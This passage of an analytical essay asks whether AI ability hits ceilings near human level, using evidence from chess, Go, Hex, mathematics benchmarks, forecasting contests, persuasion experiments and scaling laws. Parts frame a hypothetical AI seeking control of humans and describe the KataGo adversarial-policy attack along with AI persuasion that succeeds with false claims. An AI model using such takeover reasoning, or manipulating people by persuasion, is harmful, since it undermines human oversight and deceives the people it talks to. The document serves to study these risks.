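1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 800 points, or odds of 100 to 1, gives an expected score of 99 per cent. If we simply subtract Carlsen's rating from the engine's, the gap is 988 points and the odds are about 295 to 1.

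That subtraction isn't really legitimate. Elo ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool wouldn't change any predictions, and the engines on these lists play each other, not Carlsen. Even among engines, the numbers depend on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the free engine Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, but 264 points lower, at 3,829, in another shuffled variant called Chess324. Nobody doubts that Stockfish would beat Carlsen, but the margin in points is only a rough figure.

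### Are chess engines near a ceiling?

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey writes that chess engines shot past humans and then began to slow down near a limit somewhere over a rating of 3,500. He expects machines to stop at some multiple of human ability, not at the human level. His figure is hard to refute, because any higher rating is also "somewhere over 3,500", but we can check whether engines have slowed down.

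In March 2013 the top engine on CCRL's blitz list, Houdini 3, had 3,320 points, according to the forum post *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*. That is 472 points below the leader in 2026, though CCRL's volunteers have since changed the time limit and the reference computer. The release announcements for Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 give a more detailed series. They report the gain over the previous release in two ways, the second of which counts pairs of games and ignores the pairs that neither engine wins.

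| Release | Gain in Elo points | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Stockfish's gains in Elo points have hardly shrunk. If they had halved with every release, as in Walsh's series, Stockfish 19 would have gained about 6 points. But measured by game pairs, each release beat its predecessor less decisively than the previous release had beaten its own.

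The releases have also taken longer. When they announced Stockfish 11 in January 2020, its developers claimed a gain of 150 points in two years, or 75 a year. Stockfish 15 came out in April 2022 and CCRL was starting to test Stockfish 19 in September 2026, so the 186 points in the table took almost four and a half years, or about 42 a year. These are the developers' best figures from their own tests, whose conditions may have changed. Howey is right that progress has slowed, but taken at face value, the figures show engines still improving at a bit more than half their earlier pace.

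Part of the slowdown may come from draws. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts that in late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64 per cent, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 100 points. In *Diary STC rating list*, the forum poster Ed Schröder reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines, with 8,937 wins for Stockfish, 1,358 losses and 16,705 draws. This is also a lead of 100 points over the average opponent. Stockfish won 6.6 games for every one it lost, so if we leave out the draws, its lead becomes 327 points. If 90 per cent of the games had been draws, with the same ratio of wins to losses, the lead would have been 26 points.

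So an engine can keep outplaying its rivals by the same ratio while its lead in points shrinks. Strong engines often draw, as they did in 64.5 per cent of the 243,600 games on the *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025). *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) found that the share of draws rose from 1.1 to 16.2 per cent as the experimenters raised Stockfish's strength setting from 1320 to 2500, although the pattern didn't reproduce on different hardware. Among humans, draws in classical chess became more common after September 2020, when a much better engine became free to everyone, but *Technology Shocks* can't separate the engine's effect from that of other changes during the pandemic.

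Testers know about this problem, and contributors to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* suggest leaving draws out of the calculation or starting games from openings that leave one side close to winning.

Neither remedy shows whether engines are near a ceiling, because a real ceiling would also produce draws. Most experts think chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. Suppose they are right, and an engine loses one game in twenty to a perfect player and draws the rest. Its expected score is 47.5 per cent, which puts it just 17 Elo points below perfect play. It might still have a great deal to learn about positions that are hard to defend.

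The choice of scale matters as well, as it did for Thorstad's evidence from games. Elo is the logarithm of what Ord calls a player's strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A steady gain of 45 points per release therefore makes each engine about 30 per cent stronger than the last, which is linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on the other. (*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the same problem for general measures of AI.)

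None of this matters much to a human opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that engines may be able to improve for many more orders of magnitude of computing, but that beyond a certain strength they can already beat anyone. An engine rated 800 points above its opponent scores 99 per cent, and one rated 1,200 points above scores 99.9 per cent. A human opponent would struggle to notice the difference, even though the second engine is ten times stronger.

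### Games where the ceiling is known

In some games, researchers can compare a program with perfect or near-perfect play. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex suits the purpose because a bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules, and because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

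Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex with AlphaZero's method, in which a network plays against itself and a search through possible moves improves on its first guesses. The best results followed the same curve on every board size from 3×3 to 9×9. With very little training computation, the programs played no better than at random. They then gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation. The curve flattened at perfect play, and the best programs were level with MoHex, an existing Hex program.

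When Jones fitted the curve only to boards up to a certain size, it predicted the results on larger boards with little error, and the error fell exponentially as he included more boards. Each extra row multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven and added 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play. If the sevenfold growth continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much computation as on a 9×9 board. Jones couldn't test boards larger than 9×9 because there was no perfect opponent to measure against.

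This is the most successful prediction of a ceiling in the games literature covered here. It depended on a family of tasks that differ only in size, with perfect play known for each, and biology and politics have no such family.

Later work partly supports Jones. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four, where a solver can play perfectly, and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating boards, where their benchmark was close to perfect. Playing strength grew as a power of training computation, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase. This is less than half of what Jones found in Hex, and Neumann and Gros can't explain the difference. The curve had the same shape, however. In Connect Four, ratings followed the trend until the programs were within about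 10 Elo points of the perfect solver, so the rising part of the curve gave almost no sign of the ceiling.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs to play draughts and Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits. Larger networks played better up to a point, after which still larger ones played worse. The best programs at that point hadn't reached perfect play, because a set of Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

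The proposed explanation is that late positions repeat more often in some games than in others. In Connect Four, the possible games keep branching, so any particular late position is rare. In Oware and draughts, many different games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so those endings come up repeatedly in training. The larger networks got better at these late positions, which matter little for strategy, and worse at the early ones that decide the game. If this is right, the problem was the mix of training positions.

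*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar plateau in a game where we know better play is possible. The project's program levelled off about 400 points below the upper end of the range for Stockfish 13, an engine several years old. More training looked likely to add tens of points, not hundreds. The suggested remedies are a larger network, more search during self-play, and fresher, more varied training games.

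A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of a limit on how well the task can be done. It may only reflect the limits of one training method, and in Oware changing the settings was enough to get past them.

### How far can skill make up for a worse position?

An AI system that tried to take control from humans would start with fewer resources, so it matters how far skill can make up for a disadvantage. Chess players have long studied this on a small scale by playing odds games, in which the stronger player gives up material, moves or time.

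In January 2016 Nakamura, then one of the best chess players in the world, played four handicap games against the engine Komodo. Komodo gave up a pawn in two games and a rook for a knight in another, and gave Nakamura a head start of several moves in the last. The first three were draws and Komodo won the fourth. Komodo would have been a heavy favourite from the normal starting position. Four games prove little, but they suggest that giving up a pawn roughly offset the engine's advantage over a player at that level.

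Engines have since become stronger in general and better at playing with a handicap. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have trained networks specifically to play a piece down, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. People blunder more in fast games, so these results overstate how well the engine would do against a grandmaster with hours to think.

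The special training shows that "perfect play" can mean two things. One kind of perfect player never makes a move that turns a won position into a draw or a drawn one into a loss. When this player is a knight down, it is probably lost whatever it does, so by that standard all its moves are equally good, including the ones that lose at once. Another kind picks the move with the best expected result against its particular opponent, so it keeps the position complicated and waits for a mistake. It could win games that the first kind would lose, and how many depends on how often the opponent errs.

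Time odds suggest a much larger margin. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that their engine, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could match the human champion with a thousandth of his time. If the champion had two hours for his first 40 moves, Stockfish would have 7.2 seconds for the same 40 moves, or less than a fifth of a second each. The estimate was not tested in a match.

A huge advantage in speed was worth perhaps a pawn or a piece. It would be worth a different amount outside chess, where a player who is ahead can change the rules, call for help or unplug the machine. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with less material, are evidence against both the idea that superior skill always wins and the idea that whoever starts with more resources is safe.

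### Go and the circular trap

The margin over humans in Go is also large. Silver and colleagues, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), report that Master, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. If its chance of winning each game had been below 95 per cent, it would have had less than a one in twenty chance of winning all 60, so we can be fairly confident that its lead was at least 500 Elo points. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat Master by 89 games to 11, a lead of about another 360 points.

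Much of this strength comes from searching ahead through possible moves. Silver and colleagues rated the full AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 points, above any opponent. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports a rating of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's neural network without search.

Outsiders can't use AlphaGo Zero, but they can use KataGo, an open-source program built on similar principles, which turned out to have a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs beat it easily. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. People can learn this tactic too. The *Financial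 Times* reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

The arithmetic above fails here because KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings assume that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C, which Jones calls their central limitation. A rating measures how well a program does against the opponents it has met, so a highly rated program may still lose to a strategy that none of them tried.

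A 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including training on the losing positions and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the repaired program.

A system that is superhuman on average can still have blind spots that an amateur can exploit, which is some encouragement for anyone hoping that humans could defend themselves against a much more capable system. But the researchers could play a fixed copy of KataGo, which never adapted, as often as they liked until they found the weakness, while people facing a hostile system in the real world might get only one attempt.

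### Mathematics and the top of the test

A game-playing program can always meet a stronger opponent, but a score on a written test cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. The model then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

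The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The first had 50 problems. Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. When the official answer to a problem is wrong, a correct answer gets no credit, so even a perfect solver would score below 100 per cent. Correcting those answers would have raised scores somewhat even if the models had stayed the same, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

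At the top of a test, small differences in percentage can reflect large differences in ability. Ord gives the example of a system whose reliability rises to 100 per cent. Measured as the average time between failures, the same improvement goes to infinity. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails once in 10, and one that gets 99 per cent right fails once in 100. For a system that never fails, the measure is infinite because there are no failures left to count, not because the system's ability is infinite. Similarly, Astra's result shows that almost no room for improvement remains on Tier 4, but not how well the model would do on a Tier 5.

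To show that it can surpass all mathematicians put together, a machine has to solve problems that nobody has solved. A perfect score on a test wouldn't show this, because somebody had to know the answers to write the test.

In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that it said were written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

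So only part of this collection had passed a strict check when it came out. The Lean proofs are very unlikely to contain a mistake in reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that each formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a flawless proof can prove something slightly different from the conjecture in its title. Specialists have to read everything else, and 722 manuscripts would take a long time to read.

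The number of papers is also a poor measure of how far the model exceeds human ability. Many mathematical questions are open because nobody has spent a month on them. If a machine settles a thousand of those, it shows that machines can supply a great deal of competent labour, which is enough for the argument from 100,000 copies. A single verified proof of a result that the best mathematicians had attempted for decades would be better evidence that machines can think better than the best humans.

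### From narrow domains to general ability

Machines have beaten the best humans at chess and Go, which refutes the version of the argument for safety that treats human ability as a ceiling for any mind at any task. For these games, the wins also answer Kelly's question of how we know "that the limit is not us". Anyone who still expects a limit at human level has to explain why it would apply to other skills but not to these.

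A decent explanation is that in a board game, a program can generate its own experience and a computer can always tell who won. The same point weakened AlphaGo Zero as a reply to Chollet. *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that self-play creates a natural curriculum, because the opponent is always a copy of the learner and so the examples progress from easy to hard. Mathematics has no such opponent, but a computer can check the answers. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on rewarding models for verifiably correct results, and that performance may level off where results can't be checked this way, even with unlimited computing power.

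The record is also a biased sample. Researchers chose chess, Go and mathematics competitions partly because a computer can score the results. If machines were making no progress in fields where nobody can score the results, the record would hardly show it.

Success at one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. AlphaZero used the same method to learn Go, chess and shogi from scratch, but it trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained on chess is no use at shogi. The mathematics results are somewhat better evidence of general ability because they come from language models, and GPT-6 Astra can also write programs and answer questions about law. Even so, we can't infer that a model skilled at algebraic geometry would be skilled at negotiating a treaty.

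So a sceptic can fall back on the narrower claim that machines will far exceed us wherever answers are easy to check, and stay close to us elsewhere. This claim is respectable and, unlike a universal ceiling, consistent with the record of games. But it is much less reassuring, because tasks that are easy to check can also be dangerous. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether the attempt worked, and software either passes its tests or doesn't. These skills confer power, and a machine can practise them much as AlphaZero practised Go.

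## Were the predicted ceilings in forecasting and persuasion real?

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. They predicted that machines would level off near human ability in forecasting and persuasion, two skills that are much closer to politics than chess is. Their prediction can be checked at least in part, while most claims about such a ceiling are too vague to check.

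*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion piece from September 2025, repeats the prediction word for word. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

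Their general reason is that human limitations rarely matter as much as they do in chess. Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, list three kinds of limit: computational (chess), intrinsic (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). A faster machine helps with computational limits, but presumably helps much less when the task leaves little to improve or when nobody has run the experiment that would supply the answer.

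Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting involves fairly simple computation. A chess engine plays better by examining millions of positions, but an election forecaster works with some polls, some history and perhaps a spreadsheet. They expect trained teams with simple tools to "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze".

They also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Grace, they think that people owe their power to technology rather than to better brains. Many of the limits on an AI system's power come from what people let it do, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Forecasting and persuasion are good tests of this view, because an AI system far better than people at either might gain power through a text connection alone.

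The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, objected, in a version of the coincidence argument, that humans evolved on the savannah, where they didn't need to win forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point. They don't think biology alone determines human ability, since people forecast with polls, statistics and computers, and they expect AI to improve human forecasting too. This answers the argument from evolution, but it doesn't show that teams with such tools are near the limit.

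### The floor under a forecaster's errors

Forecasters usually measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. In one example from Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete at forecasting, professional forecasters put a 6 per cent chance on China's youth unemployment rate exceeding 18 per cent in August 2024, and AI systems put 62 per cent on it. The rate did exceed 18 per cent, so the professionals scored 0.94² = 0.88 and the AI systems scored 0.38² = 0.14.

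Even a perfect forecaster can't get the average down to zero. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent, and the forecaster says 70 per cent. The expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

which is the same as 0.7 × 0.3. Somebody who says 80 per cent can expect 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove, however skilled, with the information available. The second is the forecaster's mistake. Headroom in forecasting is the average of the second term for the best human forecasters.

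Nobody can observe the floor directly, because we see outcomes and not true chances. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. That score is compatible with two very different situations. If every question had a true chance of about 9 or 91 per cent, the floor would be 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082, and the superforecasters did about as well as anyone could. If somebody with the right facts could have known every answer in advance, the floor would be zero, and their forecasts were typically off by 28 percentage points.

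Better information also lowers the floor. Suppose the favourite has a 70 per cent chance in each of a large number of elections, and new polls split the elections into two equal groups, in which the favourite's chances are 95 and 45 per cent. The floor falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, even though the forecasters are no cleverer. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that better measurement and better models can reduce some so-called irreducible error, though some randomness may remain. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the floor isn't fixed. But a machine that can read more than any human team may face a lower floor, even if both could in principle find the same documents.

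### AI systems catch up with the best forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. In the earlier round, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from three companies had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best of these systems, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time.

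Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Those questions often call for judgement about one-off events, so they are closer than the database questions to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

The superforecasters in this comparison, though, made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. It warns that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

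The market questions have a stranger problem, because humans and AI systems could both see the market's price from ten days before the forecast was due (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). On the benchmark's index, always guessing 50 per cent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Someone who copied the price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more, and Cassi 5.7 more. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

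The institute's own simple AI forecasters typically scored 51.5 on these questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. So they got nearly all their apparent skill from a crowd made up largely of people. This doesn't apply equally to Cassi, which searches for news and combines several models, but a good score on market questions can come from borrowing human judgement.

Metaculus tests the prediction about teams more directly. In early 2026 it compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. The questions covered politics, geopolitics and other matters, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. In the table, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the humans did better. *AI forecasting in 2026* also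 gives the scores for the first four tournaments.

| Tournament | AI team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The humans still won in spring 2026, but by so little that chance could explain it. They did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the machines' wins tended to be larger. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every machine. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems might pass its professionals by mid-2027.

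On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI system took third. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. It also compares individual entrants, so winning it doesn't show that an AI system can beat a team that pools its forecasts.

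The results so far strain the forecasting prediction but don't refute it. The prediction allows AI systems to catch up with trained people, but not to get meaningfully ahead. We should expect machines to improve quickly and draw level with human teams whether those teams are close to the lowest achievable error or far from it. Machines would then stop improving in the first case and carry on in the second, and the results don't yet show which will happen.

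The clause about simple tools is a bigger problem. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis. If a team may use the best AI forecaster as a tool, it can always copy that system's answer, so no machine could beat the team unless the humans made the forecast worse. The prediction would then be nearly true by definition. For the prediction to be testable, "simple automated tools" has to mean something like a spreadsheet, a search engine and a program that averages forecasts. None of these comparisons was designed to test a team equipped that way.

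### How much room is left above them?

The case for a plateau in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* comes from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored. The study found that when forecasting American football games and films' box office takings, prediction markets had errors only 3 to 6 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models. The simple models may already have removed most of the avoidable error.

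Alexander answers that sports leagues work hard to make games unpredictable, since nobody would watch a contest with an obvious winner. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score from guessing 50 per cent every time. Metaculus's professionals beat the equivalent baseline by 0.13, so the limit on forecasting sport isn't the limit on forecasting geopolitics.

His three rough guesses at the highest score an AI system could reach are 56, 65 and 85, on a scale where the professionals get about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. In his example, a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will in fact happen, and systems with these three scores would on average give it 54, 56 and 62 per cent. He is about 70 per cent confident that AI systems will get far beyond the top humans.

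The highest guess assumes that the best forecasters are as far from perfection as the best chess players are. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasting isn't like chess, so this guess can't count against them without begging the question. The other two guesses compare AI with earlier improvements in forecasting, which is fairer but doesn't show where the floor is. It also isn't clear that a move from 50 to 54 per cent would count as "meaningfully" outperforming anyone, since it might make a trader rich but would hardly matter to a general planning an invasion.

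The evidence against their reason for expecting a ceiling is better. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who used to doubt that AI could compete and now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. So speed does help in forecasting, though with reading and analysis rather than calculating moves ahead. A large enough team could do the same research, but few teams could afford to do it for every question. He also thinks AI systems are not close to their ceiling, partly because some of their faults are mundane, such as failing to open certain web pages.

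An AI system that wanted to take control would have less use for ordinary forecasts than for conditional ones, which predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. Accurate forecasts of whether the Democrats will win an election are weak evidence that a system could work out how to make them lose. The experts Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected them to improve gradually.

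### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI systems with skilled humans at persuasion. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something harmless.

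The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave some of them incentives to do well. They found one group through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. A third group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

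| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap a little, but the debaters' improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

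The critic in the 2023 exchange guessed that even infinite intelligence would only double a persuader's chance of success. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans. Existing systems have already done up to twice as well as people. But changing somebody's answer on a questionnaire is much easier than getting them to do something.

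Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI systems write at human speed and length. Normally the systems replied in under a second with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and their factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This looks like the kind of limit Narayanan illustrates with chess, where the machine wins because it does more in the same time. It also gives the ceiling hypothesis some support, since the AI systems were no more persuasive than the best humans at the same speed and length.

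Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of the AI systems' advantage, and across their experiments it does predict persuasion well. But it can't explain all of it, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down systems with fewer claims. The systems made 12 per conversation, while the debaters made only four or five, judging from the increase the researchers report. More worryingly, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

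In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. They found no lasting effect on donations from either. The fading matters a lot to somebody who wants to win an election next year, but less to somebody who needs a single action, such as a bank transfer, before the conversation ends.

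Taken literally, the prediction about persuasion is still untested. Donating a pound to a children's charity leaves people slightly poorer, but donors usually want to help children, so the AI system did not get them to act against their own interests in any serious sense. Nor did it do so when it changed their minds about a policy. A real test would have to involve something people would regret, like revealing a password or handing their savings to a swindler. People may resist such requests however well somebody argues for them. But the evidence does refute the more general idea that trained humans are about as persuasive as anyone can be, at least for text conversations between strangers. It remains open whether that idea holds for speech, between old friends, when the stakes are high, or for experienced salespeople and negotiators.

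Even if there is a ceiling on persuading people against their interests, it only limits the chance of success in each conversation. A swindler who succeeds once in a thousand attempts has to find a thousand people to talk to, but an AI system can talk to them all at once.

### How much depends on the two predictions

If both predictions failed, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be weakened less than one might expect. In the guide they write that their framework predicts slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall" but because people and institutions adopt technology slowly. They don't claim that AI progress will stop. Their case for safety rests mainly on control. They think people can keep AI systems in check without first giving them the right goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard. Someone could accept all of this and still expect machines to become much better forecasters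 than we are.

They would find it harder to keep another premise, that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The idea of a machine far ahead of the best humans is coherent enough, and they would lose two of their best candidates for tasks where a machine couldn't get that far ahead if forecasting and persuasion turn out to have a lot of room for improvement beyond the best humans.

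Some arguments for AI safety still rest on limits on calculation. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the possible outcomes of an action multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all against a realistic goal. He concludes that this rules out the scenario in which almost any goal leads an AI system to seek power. But as with the complexity argument, the limit applies equally to people, and many of them seek power anyway. Heylighen also accepts that programs may eventually make better decisions than humans.

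## Can scaling trends reveal a ceiling before it is reached?

Developers of language models have a formula for how much a model improves when they train it with more computing power. The formula includes a limit on that improvement, so it might seem possible, with enough data, to find the ceiling years before a system reaches it.

### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. A common form is

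error = E + A·C^(−α).

For a language model, the error is its average surprise at the next piece of text, which is small when the model gave that piece a high probability. C is the computing used in training. E is the irreducible error, the part that stays however large C becomes. A is the size of the rest of the error when C is 1, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. (This A is a constant and has nothing to do with the A that stands for capability in the growth equations.)

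Suppose E is 1.7, A is 1 and α is 0.15, with C counted in multiples of the smallest training run. These numbers are only an example, though in a realistic range.

| Computing | Error above the floor | Total error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.700 | |
| 10 | 0.708 | 2.408 | 0.292 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 2.201 | 0.207 |
| 1,000 | 0.355 | 2.055 | 0.146 |
| 10,000 | 0.251 | 1.951 | 0.104 |
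| 100,000 | 0.178 | 1.878 | 0.073 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 1.826 | 0.052 |

Every tenfold increase in computing removes 29 per cent of the error that remains above the floor, so more computing always helps, but each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. A developer needs about a hundred times as much computing to halve that error, and another hundred times as much to halve it again.

The floor is an extrapolation, because no model has reached it. A second formula, with E at 1.5, A at 1.2 and α at 0.121, gives predictions that differ from those in the table by less than 1 per cent over the first hundredfold increase in computing. After a millionfold increase, it predicts an error of 1.73 instead of 1.83. Someone with only the first three rows, and a little noise in them, couldn't tell which floor was right.

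OpenAI researchers published influential laws of this kind for language models in 2020. In 2022 a DeepMind team revised them with a formula that treats model size and data separately, known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. The rule of thumb that Forethought applied to the brain, 20 pieces of data per connection, comes from that work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinchilla as still the basic formula for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, and most of its scaling laws are unpublished.

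A scaling law also describes only one way of training. With 2026 methods, predicting text as well as GPT-2 takes about a 700th of the computing it took in 2019, when GPT-2 was released. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms improve faster for large models (by a factor of about 2.5 a year) than for small ones (about 1.5). If that is right, a curve that fits small models very well can still give wrong predictions for large ones.

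### Why the floor on text prediction is not a ceiling on ability

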